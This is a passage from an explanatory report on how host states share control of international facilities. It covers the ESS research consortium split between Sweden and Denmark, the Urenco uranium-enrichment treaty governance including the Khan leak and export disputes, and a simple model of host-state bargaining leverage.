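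ESA's Convention gives some financial protection if a host state leaves. The state must compensate ESA for any property ESA loses on its territory, unless the two agree that ESA can keep using the site. If Germany gave notice in March 2027, its membership would end at the close of 2028, leaving less than two years to negotiate or move the control centre. The SKAO's treaty imposes no such duty to compensate, although a departing member must normally meet its existing obligations first. Compensation would help ESA build a new control centre, but ESA would still have to control its spacecraft until the centre was ready.

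## What does EU law offer a research facility split between Sweden and Denmark?

ESA and the SKAO each needed a treaty before they could make agreements with their hosts. Since 2009, EU law has allowed research facilities to start without one, as a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC). The European Commission, the EU's executive, creates an ERIC by a decision, and every EU country has to recognize it as a legal person. The European Spallation Source (ESS), which has an accelerator in Lund, Sweden, and a data centre in the Copenhagen area, is an ERIC.

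Researchers will use neutrons at ESS to study materials. Its accelerator fires protons at a rotating tungsten wheel, which releases neutrons. Instruments direct these at a sample to find out where its atoms are and how they move. An ESS engineer interviewed in *The ESS Case* (Baioni, 2026) expected the facility to start by producing about five petabytes of data a year. The data centre, now at the Technical University of Denmark, manages the data and provides the software to analyse them.

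The two sites are on opposite sides of the Øresund, the strait between Sweden and Denmark. No ESS building or tunnel crosses the border, so ESS does not need rules like CERN's for police and customs between the two halves of one site.

### Close to its first neutrons

ESS's *Statutes of the European Spallation Source ERIC* (2021) planned the first neutrons for 2019 and steady operation from 2026. The project is about eight years behind on the first neutrons. In July 2026, ESS (2026) finished a second round of tests that sent the proton beam through the full accelerator into an absorbing block. A schedule ESS (2026) presented in April gave 27 January 2027 as the date for sending the beam to the tungsten target. Outside scientists should be able to start experiments at the beginning of 2028, according to LINXS's *Giovanna Fragneto*, an interview with ESS's science director.

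The facility will be smaller than the statutes describe. It was designed for 5 megawatts of beam power and 22 instruments. Under the April schedule, the construction project will end with an accelerator capable of at least 2 megawatts, a demonstration at about half a megawatt, and six or seven instruments ready for use.

### How the Commission creates an ERIC

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009) sets out how states can create a European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC). The founding states send the Commission a request, draft statutes and a description of the facility. The host state must also declare that it recognizes the ERIC as an international body for tax purposes, and the Commission must refuse the request if this declaration is missing. The Commission asks independent experts for their views and then either creates the ERIC or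 explains why it won't.

An ERIC's members must include at least one EU country and two others that are either in the EU or associated with its research programme. Other countries and international organizations can join too, but EU and associated countries must together hold most of the votes. The facility must also be open to researchers from across Europe and do mainly non-commercial work.

ESS has 13 members. Unlike at CERN, a member's voting power depends on how much it pays. Until the operation phase starts, votes are proportional to contributions to construction. Sweden is paying 35% of the original budget, so it should have at least that share of the votes. Decisions on the annual budget, the Director General or closing ESS need 67% of the votes, so the other members can't pass them if Sweden votes against.

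Sweden can't impose its wishes either, because any proposal fails if more than half of the members vote against it. Cost increases, new members and changes to the statutes need a unanimous vote, which the statutes define as at least 90% of the votes and none against. Denmark, with at least 12.5%, could block such a decision by abstaining. Moving the seat away from Lund would require a unanimous vote and then the Commission's approval, so Sweden could veto that too.

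If ESS runs into debt, the regulation also normally limits the members' liability to their contributions, though they may agree to accept more. The ESS statutes limit each member's liability to one year's contribution. For Denmark, this would be around 50 to 55 million kroner at 2013 prices in a normal year of full operation. ESS must take out insurance against the risks of building and running the facility, but a supplier with a very large unpaid bill might still recover only part of it.

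### Which law comes first

Under the regulation, EU law is the first source of law for an ERIC's creation and internal affairs. The law of the country where the ERIC has its seat fills the gaps, and the ERIC's statutes and internal rules come third.

EU law, Swedish law and ESS's own statutes all govern its accounts. The EU regulation requires an ERIC to follow the applicable law on preparing, auditing and publishing accounts, which for ESS is Swedish law because its seat is in Lund. *Prop. 2014/15:4*, the Swedish Government's bill adapting Swedish law to ERICs, requires an ERIC to publish annual accounts and use an authorized or approved auditor. Under the statutes, the ESS Council, the governing body, appoints the auditors for four years.

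An ERIC may also work in a country where it doesn't have its seat. The regulation mentions this only in its preamble, which envisages applying that country's law to specific matters chosen in the statutes. ESS's statutes do this for employment.

Radiation safety isn't an internal matter, so it falls outside this list. The preamble leaves EU countries free to apply any laws that don't conflict with the regulation, and Swedish radiation law applies to ESS much as it would to a company.

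### International for tax and purchasing

The regulation treats an ERIC as an international organization for tax and procurement purposes. An ERIC can therefore buy goods and services without paying value-added tax (VAT) or excise duties, and it doesn't have to follow the EU's ordinary procedures for public contracts. It must still adopt its own purchasing rules, which must respect transparency, non-discrimination and competition.

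ESS's statutes limit its VAT exemption to purchases above 300 euros made for official, non-commercial work. The exemption also covers purchases that members make for ESS, and many members contribute equipment instead of cash. A German laboratory can therefore buy parts for an ESS instrument without paying VAT.

The host still has some influence over how generous the tax relief is. Sweden's first agreement with the planned consortium exempted only listed goods and services, according to the Riksdag's *2015/16:UbU7*, a Swedish parliamentary committee report. The final agreement, in Utrikesdepartementet's *Avtal mellan Sveriges regering och Eric-konsortiet för den Europeiska spallationskällan* (2016), covers all goods and services for ESS's operations. It also exempts ESS from energy tax on large electricity purchases. That exemption is probably worth a lot, since the whole facility will eventually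 use more than 250 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Baioni's interview.

### What ESS lacks compared with CERN

The Swedish agreement has only three articles, on legal status, indirect taxes and final provisions, while CERN's agreement with Switzerland has 31. Sweden amended its Immunity and Privileges Act for ESS, but the Swedish Government's *Prop. 2015/16:77* shows that the purpose was the tax exemption. Neither the Swedish agreement nor the ERIC Regulation gives ESS immunity from courts or makes its buildings inviolable.

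| Situation | CERN | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| A builder wants to claim unpaid money | Arbitration | Ordinary courts |
| An inspector wants to enter a building | CERN's consent, with a few exceptions | Ordinary national powers |
| A new machine is ready to start | Safety file for both hosts to certify | Permit from the Swedish regulator |
| An employee disputes a dismissal | Tribunal for international staff | Ordinary courts |
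| Members disagree with the organization | CERN's own procedures | Court of Justice of the EU |

Unlike the builders of CERN's LEP tunnel, a builder with a claim against ESS could simply sue, and EU rules would determine which country's courts would hear the case.

The last row of the table is a significant concession by Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom. They belong to ESS but not to the EU, yet they accept the EU's court as the judge of their disputes with ESS and with one another about it.

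### A software developer in Denmark

Under Article 28 of the statutes, the law of the country where employees habitually work governs their contracts. A developer who lives in Malmö, Sweden, and works for ESS at the Danish data centre would therefore have a contract under Danish law, even though ESS has its seat in Sweden. The Danish Working Environment Authority would deal with unsafe conditions in the office, and the developer could normally bring a claim for unfair dismissal in Denmark. Unlike ESA, which pleaded immunity against Waite and Kennedy, ESS couldn't block the claim that way.

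The statutes also describe the data centre's staff as supporting operations on site in Lund. A developer who goes there one day a week would presumably stay under Danish law. If the developer gradually came to spend most of the week in Lund, Swedish law would probably apply instead, though it might not be obvious when the change happened.

ESS also has no equivalent of the cards that the French and Swiss foreign ministries issue to CERN's staff. Under its statutes, each member is to make it easier for other members' citizens to move and live there, but only "subject to the requirements of national legislation". EU citizens already have the right to work in both countries, but an Indian developer with a Danish work permit would normally need separate permission from the Swedish authorities to take a job in Lund. The ordinary rules between Sweden and Denmark, not the statutes, determine which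 country taxes or insures people who live on one side of the Øresund and work on the other.

### A radiation permit in Sweden

The accelerator is entirely in Sweden, so a single regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, licenses it. The authority checks the accelerator against the Radiation Protection Act, its own regulations and the conditions of each permit. The authority's *European Spallation Source (ESS)* divides the review into four steps: admissibility, installation, trial operation and routine operation.

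A Swedish company, ESS AB, received the first permit in July 2014. The ERIC, which was about to replace the company, needed the permit too. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Tillstånd för European Spallation Source ERIC* (2015) transferred it from 1 October 2015, after the authority had looked at the Commission's decision and the ERIC's organization number from the Swedish tax agency. The paperwork was much the same as for a business that changes its legal form.

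The permit let ESS acquire and keep equipment designed to produce radiation, but not produce radiation. ESS had to keep the company's written promises and get approval before changing them. The authority could add conditions at any time, and ESS could appeal.

ESS received its permit for trial operation with neutrons on 11 February 2026, according to ESS (2026). The permit lasts five years, and ESS will need another one for routine operation.

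CERN didn't want a national licence, but ESS shows that national licensing can work for a large international machine. Licensing also gives Sweden more formal control over ESS than either France or Switzerland has over CERN's accelerators.

### How the two hosts divided the work and the bill

In February 2007, Sweden offered to host ESS and pay about 30% of the investment. Denmark then joined the bid. According to ESS's *Denmark and Sweden plan to co-host the European Spallation Source*, negotiators agreed that Copenhagen would get the data centre if Lund won. The two countries also hoped to raise half the construction costs from the Nordic and Baltic region. Research ministers chose Lund in May 2009.

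Sweden took on most of the risk. It guaranteed the other European countries that the region would pay its half of the cost. According to a 2010 paper published by the Danish parliament (Folketinget), Sweden also offered to guarantee the remaining 15% if the large European countries paid 35%. Denmark's share was 12.5%.

| Matter | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Seat, accelerator, target and instruments | Data centre |
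| Construction contribution, 2013 prices | 645 million euros | 230 million euros |
| Planned share of operating costs at full operation | About 10% | About 5% |
| Dismantling costs above the shared limit | Apparently all | Apparently none |

The contributions of Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Estonia add up to almost exactly half of the 1,843 million euro budget. Denmark took 26.316% of the Swedish company that prepared the project, according to ESS's *Denmark becomes shareholder in European Spallation Source*, and is paying nearly the same share, about 26.3%, of the two hosts' joint contribution.

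*Aktstykke nr. 134* (2014), a request from the Danish research ministry (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet) to parliament's finance committee, gives the shares of the operating costs. The hosts together cover 15%, and each country's share of the rest depends on how much its scientists use the facility.

Denmark's contribution is about seven times the 32 million euros budgeted for building the fairly small data centre it hosts. In return, Danish scientists also get a world-class neutron source just across the water, and Danish institutions can supply equipment.

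The Danish ministry calls both countries hosts, but the statutes refer to "the host state" in the singular. This matters when ESS closes, which the planners expected in 2065. The members share the cost of dismantling it up to three years' operating budget, and the host state pays anything above that. On the original figures, the limit would be about 420 million euros and the estimated cost 177 million. That leaves Sweden a comfortable margin, though a forecast that far ahead may be unreliable.

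### Was the faster route worth it?

Treaty organizations became harder to create in Europe from the 1970s because several parliaments had to approve each one, according to Europhysics News (2020). The ERIC avoids this requirement, and ESS's final steps were fairly quick. Denmark's government asked its finance committee in August 2014 for permission to join the application, and the Commission created the ERIC on 19 August 2015. By comparison, the SKAO's treaty took 22 months to enter into force after it was signed.

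But this comparison overstates the ERIC's advantage, because governments that avoid drafting and ratifying a treaty still have to agree on funding. ESS became an ERIC more than six years after ministers chose Lund, and most of that time went on negotiating who would pay. Some partner countries still needed their parliaments' approval before they could sign. Meanwhile, the Swedish company did the preparatory work. ESS's *The European Spallation Source Changes Legal Status as the First ERIC* describes how the company then transferred its assets, obligations and staff to the new organization.

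Europhysics News also notes that members' funding commitments are less firm in an ERIC than in a treaty organization. ESS's members must give three years' notice to leave, and none could leave before 31 December 2026. A member that gives notice this month could leave at the end of 2029, after the ESS Council has decided what the member owes.

The more convincing advantage is that EU law was already in place. CERN and its hosts needed nearly twenty years to settle which labour law covers contractors' workers, whereas ESS could adopt an existing EU rule for its own staff. Having two separate sites also helped ESS, because most people work in only one country.

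In exchange, the Commission has powers over ESS that no outside body has over CERN. Changes to the essential parts of the statutes need its approval, and it can object to other changes within 60 days. If an ERIC seriously breaks the law and doesn't correct the breach, the Commission may repeal the decision that created it, which forces it to wind up. The EU can also amend the regulation, as it did in 2013 to make it easier for associated countries to take part. Switzerland and Norway benefited from that change, but they have no vote on future amendments.

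This was a sensible bargain for Sweden and Denmark, because both were already subject to EU law and their courts and regulators are reliable. The ERIC form only partly covers a facility that also has sites outside Europe. The European Commission lists one such ERIC, the gamma-ray observatory CTAO, which has its seat in Italy, its data centre in Germany and telescopes in Spain and Chile. The regulation gives CTAO legal capacity in Italy, Germany and Spain, but it can't do so in Chile.

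## How do three governments share control of Urenco's uranium enrichment technology?

Britain, the Netherlands and Germany supervise Urenco under a treaty that gives each of them a veto over exports, because the company's enrichment technology could also help a country build nuclear weapons. The host states of CERN and ESS have little reason to worry about who learns how the machines work, since both organizations exist to produce and share knowledge.

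### Why enrichment is sensitive

World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) explains that natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form most reactors need. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for ordinary reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

Turning reactor fuel into weapons material takes less enrichment than these percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant that could remove only the other atoms would have to take away 825 of them to reach 4%, then only about 167 more to reach 90%. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, but most of the enrichment work is still done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel.

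Governments therefore have to control both the uranium and the knowledge of how to enrich it. Inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, but it is much harder to find out whether somebody has copied a document.

### The Treaty of Almelo

In the 1960s, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were all developing gas centrifuges, the machines Urenco uses. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, they drew up a declaration of principles in November 1968. They signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it entered into force on 19 July 1971.

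The English text of the three governments' agreement is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). They agreed to promote joint companies that would build and run enrichment plants as a business. Each country, or the firms it chose, could take an equal share. No government could exploit the centrifuge commercially on its own.

Article VI requires the three governments to make sure that nothing from the collaboration helps a state without nuclear weapons to get them. This rule expressly covers the treaty's own members. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so it mattered most for West Germany and the Netherlands. The joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons in any country, including Britain.

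A Joint Committee supervises all this. Each government has one representative and one vote, the chair changes every year, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on:

- how inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium to weapons, a system known as safeguards;
- classified information and security procedures;
- any transfer of information, equipment or material outside the three countries;
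- the location of major plants;
- changes to the make-up of the joint companies.

The companies have to carry out the committee's directives.

Decisions must be unanimous, so each government has a veto, but a veto can only stop actions that need the governments' joint approval. The Dutch government can stop an export by objecting to it. But if it objects to poor security at a British plant, Britain can veto the directive that would correct the problem. The Dutch could then ask for arbitration, but under Article VIII any other party can block arbitration on security grounds.

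Since 1981, any of the three governments has been able to leave on one year's notice. If one left, the rules on peaceful use, safeguards and secrecy would stay in force until the governments agreed on replacements. The 1965 treaty between CERN's hosts has no similar provision.

### Owners, managers and supervisors

Urenco is an English private limited company. According to Urenco, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares through holding companies. Two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third equally.

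| Role | Who has it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | British and Dutch governments, E.ON and RWE | Matters reserved for shareholders |
| Managers | Urenco's board and executives, under English company law | Customers, contracts and investment |
| Treaty supervisors | British, Dutch and German governments | Exports, technology transfer, secrecy and changes of ownership |
| National regulators | Authorities in each plant's country | Safety and operating permits |

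The German government has therefore had a full vote on the Joint Committee without owning any shares. In March 2026, it told members of parliament that it and its partners supervise Urenco to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but that business decisions belong to the company (Bundestag, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company*, 2026).

Urenco used to send Russia depleted uranium, the material left over after enrichment. The German government said it had had no objection on weapons grounds and did not supervise the company's contracts. Urenco itself ended its supply relations with Russia in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

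The governments that jointly supervise Urenco may not each know what happens at every plant. When German members of parliament asked how much uranium Urenco had enriched for which customers, their government answered that it either lacked the details, especially for the Dutch and British plants, or had to keep them confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the use of nuclear material at all four of Urenco's sites. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, also does so in Germany and the Netherlands, as do national regulators in Britain and the United States.

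### Bringing in the United States and France

The Treaty of Almelo lets the three governments make joint agreements with other countries. They used this power in 1992 to sign the Treaty of Washington, which set up a framework for a joint venture in the United States using the European technology. The treaty's text appears in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012). The venture's first plan, for a plant in Louisiana, failed. Urenco eventually built a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010.

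The United States has a great deal of power over that plant through its own regulator, but it didn't get a seat on the Joint Committee. It also accepted that the plant would serve only peaceful purposes. The three governments could insist on this because they could withhold the technology.

France was a more difficult partner because its nuclear company, Areva, competed with Urenco but wanted to use Urenco's centrifuges. The two companies agreed to share a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges, while each would run its own plants and compete for customers. Areva's successor, Orano, now owns half of ETC.

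The Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005, gave ETC a legal framework. In the text published by the UK government, the preamble records that Areva would not use the process to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. France accepted a similar limit for plants built on its territory. A committee of all four governments supervises the arrangement.

Separating the manufacturer from the operators means fewer people need the most sensitive information, because a company can buy and run a centrifuge without learning how to make one. The three original partners had learned in the 1970s that giving too many people access to this information was dangerous.

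### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He was not supposed to have access to the most secret parts of the project, but in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo enrichment plant, helping to translate German documents on centrifuges into Dutch.

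By 1975 Dutch officials had become suspicious of Khan, and that autumn FDO moved him to less sensitive work. In December he left for Pakistan with copied information and the names of suppliers, and soon took charge of an enrichment programme there. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Nobody asked the Joint Committee for permission to send anything to Pakistan, so no government had a request to veto. Britain and West Germany helped set the common security rules, but they didn't choose FDO's staff or supervise its offices. By the time the affair became public in 1979, the information was already in Pakistan, though the two governments could still complain to the Dutch government and press for tighter rules.

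In 1983 an Amsterdam court convicted Khan in absentia of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities hadn't properly served the summons.

Sharing the technology probably made Khan's theft more damaging. Because the three countries pooled their research, a weakness at a Dutch laboratory in Amsterdam exposed German secrets as well as Dutch ones. Khan might have found another way to get centrifuges for Pakistan, but it would surely have taken longer without these documents and contacts.

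### Reactor fuel for Brazil

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil nuclear reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can also be used in weapons. Urenco was to enrich the uranium for the first of the German reactors.

Many members of the Dutch parliament objected. Brazil had not joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire such weapons. The critics didn't think ordinary inspections were enough, and wanted international control over the storage of any plutonium that Brazil extracted from the fuel.

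This time the Netherlands had a strong legal position. Article II of the Treaty of Almelo requires a unanimous decision before Urenco exports uranium from any of its plants outside the three countries. Under the treaty's terms, moving the order from Almelo to Capenhurst in England would not have avoided the Dutch veto. The Dutch government could also delay the expansion of the Almelo plant, which Urenco wanted partly to meet orders like this one.

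But West Germany badly wanted the reactor sale, and Britain wanted Urenco to keep its customers. If the Dutch refused for too long, their partners might build new capacity elsewhere or stop relying on the Netherlands. In 1978 the Dutch government accepted the export, on the understanding that there would be special arrangements for storing the plutonium.

The three governments reached a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. The Dutch didn't stop the sale, but they got a condition that West Germany had not originally asked of Brazil. The quarrel also hurt the Dutch, probably by making a plant on German soil more attractive to West Germany, which went on to open its own enrichment plant at Gronau in 1985.

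Export conditions have since become more routine. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, in a letter during the 2019–2020 session that uranium exports from the EU need a formal assurance from the receiving government covering civilian use, physical protection and any re-export. The material must also stay under IAEA supervision for as long as it remains under that country's jurisdiction.

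### The sale that never happened

After Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, RWE and E.ON had little reason to own an enrichment company. The British government wanted to sell too. On 22 April 2013 it announced that it would sell some or all of its shares, after its Dutch and German partners had agreed, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The Dutch government was the most cautious of the sellers. It had previously been reluctant to give up its stake, but that May it announced its intention to sell. Its announcement, *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013), states that a sale could take place only with effective safeguards for non-proliferation, nuclear safety and security of supply.

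The Netherlands could insist on this because it could keep its own third and stop the others from selling theirs. The Joint Committee has to approve any sale of shares by consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The earlier agreement that Britain mentioned allowed the sale process to begin, but each government could still reject a particular buyer.

A new owner would not have gained control over exports or secrets. In *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*, the UK government promised that the Joint Committee's supervision would continue. This was a reasonable answer to the fear that an investor might sell the technology to the highest bidder, but it didn't fully address the Dutch concerns, because a private owner could still close a plant, cut spending on security or favour some customers over others.

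No sale followed, probably in part because the Dutch conditions made the shares harder to sell and the negotiations longer. No government seems to have had to veto a specific buyer. By 2020, members of the Dutch House of Representatives were asking which new public safeguards had ever justified treating the Dutch state's stake as temporary.

### Higher-enriched fuel and national permits

Urenco has recently begun to make fuel with higher enrichment. Fuel with between 5% and 10% uranium-235, known as LEU+, can stay in a reactor longer. Some new reactor designs need HALEU, which can be enriched to just under 20%.

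| Plant | Development | Permission or government support |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, United States | First commercial LEU+ in November 2026 | US regulator allowed enrichment up to 10% in September 2025 |
| Capenhurst, Britain | Five-day LEU+ trial in spring 2026, with samples at 7% | British regulator allowed the trial |
| Capenhurst, Britain | Planned HALEU plant | British government allocated £196 million in 2024 |
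| Gronau, Germany | Uranium leaving the plant may contain at most 5% | German permit |
| Almelo, Netherlands | No HALEU plans known to the German government in March 2026 | None needed so far |

World Nuclear News reported the American details in *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026) and the trial in *Urenco's Capenhurst site produces LEU+ in first trial run*. The UK government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use* describes the HALEU funding, which is meant to provide a commercial supply from 2031. Russia is currently the only commercial source of HALEU.

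Urenco is also adding centrifuges in New Mexico. Six of the eight planned groups were running by October, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026). In August, the company began a further expansion at the same site, with the US energy secretary at the ceremony (World Nuclear News, *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity*, 2026).

For each of these changes, the permits that Urenco and the governments have announced came from the country where the plant stands. The Treaty of Almelo does not limit how highly uranium can be enriched for civilian fuel. The Joint Committee must approve the site of any major new plant in the three countries, so it presumably considered the HALEU plant at Capenhurst. Germans can find out what the Gronau permit allows, but they cannot easily learn how their government voted on Capenhurst because the committee works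 in private.

### Britain asks for submarine fuel

A British request in 2026 is a much harder test of the treaty. The government announced in the UK Parliament's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) that it was exploring how to resume producing reactor fuel for defence in a way consistent with the NPT. On 29 June 2026, Urenco disclosed that Britain had formally asked for its help.

British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains why the Treaty of Almelo probably doesn't prevent Britain from producing this uranium. Article VI bans the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but a submarine reactor isn't a nuclear weapon. The ban on using centrifuges outside the partnership covers only commercial work, so Britain could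 build a separate military plant. The Joint Committee also has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member government.

Article IV, which the Panel doesn't discuss, may be an obstacle. A government may use information from its partners only for the purposes of the collaboration, "except as may otherwise be agreed". A military plant based on German and Dutch research would seem to need such an agreement.

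The Dutch government considers the matter settled. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, foreign minister Berendsen (2026) told parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company had to cooperate. That reservation might be the kind of agreement that Article IV requires. But the Panel found it unclear whether anyone had recorded it at the time, and the Dutch government refused to publish further details.

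*Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026) reported in August that Urenco had confirmed the request concerned Capenhurst. The Panel doubted that the partners would accept military production in the existing commercial plant and thought a separate facility would be more practical. Britain could still build one on the same site.

The partners may have a better chance of blocking the project as shareholders than as treaty members. Any new plant would need centrifuges from ETC, and the Panel argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives there to vote against supplying them. France seems best placed to do this because Orano owns half of ETC, but the Panel considers a French objection very unlikely. Germany would find it harder than the Panel's argument suggests, because RWE and E.ON own the German shares and the government would have to persuade them first.

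In November 2026 it emerged that the German government planned to take over the two utilities' shares for about 4 billion euros, according to *Militärische Interessen* (2026) on the anti-nuclear website umweltFAIRaendern. A news agency report, *Bericht* (2026), gave geostrategic reasons for the plan.

taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) suggested that Germany was probably interested in military uses too. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because "geostrategic" could equally mean replacing Russian fuel or keeping the shares away from a foreign buyer. Mona Neubaur, the minister responsible for nuclear supervision in the state where Gronau lies, was nonetheless appalled, as Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, reported. If the Joint Committee treats this like any other sale of shares, Britain and the Netherlands will both have to approve it.

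### Cautious exports and uneven security

The Joint Committee works best on exports, where the most cautious government's position prevails. In the Brazilian case, this gave the Netherlands, the smallest of the three countries, real influence over a large German contract. Through the committee, the three governments also set terms for the United States and France before either received the technology.

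Neither Germany nor the Netherlands has built nuclear weapons. This isn't due to the treaty alone, because both countries also joined the NPT and accepted outside inspectors. But the treaty let West Germany have an enrichment industry without building a purely national one, which would have worried many of its neighbours in 1970. The arrangement also made commercial sense. By 2013 Urenco had about 31% of the world market, according to the UK government.

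Secrecy depends on the least careful participant, because strict security at a German laboratory can't protect documents that a lax laboratory in Amsterdam also holds. Adding a country to the partnership therefore adds a government that can stop a bad export, but also more employees and subcontractors who might leak the technology. The common security rules in the Treaty of Almelo help only if someone checks that every contractor follows them, and a partner that suspects a problem needs a way to investigate directly. The treaty provides for exchanges of visits to check safeguards on nuclear material, but its main articles give no government a general right to inspect security at another's sites.

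## Does adding a host state reduce the leverage of each one?

Urenco's governments get their vetoes from a treaty. Most host states have leverage without a veto, because they can withhold things an organization needs, such as permits, electricity or access to its own buildings. A second host greatly reduces the first one's leverage if its site can take over the first site's work, but if the organization needs both sites, either host can halt all its work.

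### Measuring a host's leverage

A host's leverage is roughly what the organization would lose if that host withdrew:

L(i) = V(all sites) − V(all sites except i)

Here i is the host, and V is the value of the work that can continue. Suppose an organization has one site in each of two countries and does work worth 100 million euros a year.

| Type of sites | Work that continues if one host withdraws | Leverage of each host |
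|---|---|---|
| Complementary: the organization needs both | 0 | 100 million |
| Partly substitutable: each site can do 70% of the work | 70 million | 30 million |
| Fully substitutable: each site can do all of it | 100 million | 0 |

If the organization can move, its loss from a host state's withdrawal is temporary. Suppose it could replace one of the partly substitutable sites in four years for 200 million euros, and would lose work worth 120 million during the move. The withdrawal would then cost it 320 million, so it shouldn't concede more than that to keep the site, however long it had planned to stay.

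The host would lose something too if it closed the site. If it would lose thousands of jobs, the organization may reasonably doubt that it would close the site over a small tax bill. L(i) is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a host can obtain than to a forecast of what it will get.

### Two hosts that can each stop everything

With complementary sites, the two hosts' leverage adds up to 200 million euros, twice what the work is worth, so they can't both get all of it. The Shapley value is one way to estimate how the parties might share the work's value. It averages how much each party adds on joining the project, across every order in which they could join.

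| Arrangement | Organization | Each host | Hosts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Two hosts, both necessary | 33 million | 33 million | 67 million |
| Two hosts, either sufficient | 67 million | 17 million | 33 million |

A second complementary host therefore reduces the first one's expected share, but only because the organization must now satisfy another government, and it ends up with less than before.

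*Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) applied this method to the pipelines that carried Russian gas to Western Europe. Transit countries such as Ukraine and Belarus were in much the same position as host states. In January 2009, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off the main route for two weeks.

Ukraine and Belarus had strong bargaining positions when the model included only existing pipelines. When it also included pipelines that Russia could build, Russia was clearly dominant. A version that allowed for construction delays came closest to the terms the two countries had obtained around 2001. An alternative site that is planned but not built should therefore reduce a host's leverage somewhat, but less than one that is ready to use.

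The first good alternative also seems to matter most. In a related model, Hubert and Cobanli found that Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea, gave Russia much more bargaining power, while a second bypass, South Stream, added little. But these pipelines avoided the transit countries altogether, and an international organization can rarely avoid host states in the same way, because almost any new site comes with a new host.

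### The chance of a stoppage

Suppose each of two hosts has a 10% chance of blocking its site within a decade, and neither host's decision affects the other's.

If each host has a 10% chance of blocking its site, independently of the other, an organization that needs both sites has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance of a stoppage. If either site is enough, work stops only if both hosts block their sites, which has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance. That figure is a little too high, because the two blocks might come in different years.

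With a single host, the risk would be 10%, so a second host either nearly doubles the risk or cuts it by 90%. The reduction depends heavily on the assumption that the two hosts' risks are independent. In the middle row below, there is a 5% chance of a common crisis that blocks both sites, and each host's total risk is still 10%.

| How the hosts' decisions are related | Stoppage if both sites are necessary | Stoppage if either is sufficient |
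|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| Partly due to a common crisis | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| Always the same | 10% | 10% |

Allied host states may well impose the same sanctions or export controls in the same week. A shared supplier can also halt work at both sites without either government acting.

CERN came fairly close to this in 2022, when Europe was short of energy. It ended that year's accelerator run two weeks early and planned to cut operation by 20% in 2023, according to CERN (2022). It also signed an agreement that let its French supplier, EDF, request power reductions of three to six hours a day at two days' notice, and CERN would try to comply. Physics World reported that CERN was buying 70% to 75% of its electricity at a French regulated price. CERN was therefore relying mostly on one of its two host states for power.

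### Where the real cases lie

The LHC is the clearest case of complementary sites. Its beam has to travel around the whole ring, which crosses the border, so Switzerland has as much leverage over the machine as France, and each host's security clause lets it act alone. Some of CERN's smaller experiments might continue without the LHC, so a single host may not be able to stop all of CERN's work.

Leverage is much less balanced at ESS. If Sweden withdrew, ESS could not produce neutrons, whereas a Danish withdrawal would force it to find another data centre, which would be disruptive but surely possible.

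The SKA Observatory's two telescopes do different work, so Australia and South Africa each have leverage over roughly half of its science. At ESA, France has far more leverage through Kourou than Britain has through Harwell.

Urenco's plants all enrich uranium, so they can partly replace one another, but each government would keep its treaty veto even if its local plant closed. Switzerland has leverage at EuroAirport even though it doesn't provide the land, because most passengers fly with airlines that use Swiss traffic rights.

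### What if the hosts cooperate?

When two sites can substitute for each other, each host has little leverage only if the hosts act separately. In *Tax Competition When Governments Lack Commitment*, Janeba (2000) studied a company that builds plants in two countries before their governments set its taxes. Barton summarizes the result in *Government Collusion in Janeba’s Model of Multijurisdictional Tax Competition*. If each plant can do all the work, the governments undercut each other until the tax falls to zero. If each can do only 70%, each government can expect to collect 30% of the value of the work, which equals L(i). To limit its taxes this way, the company pays for plants with a combined capacity of 140% of what it needs.

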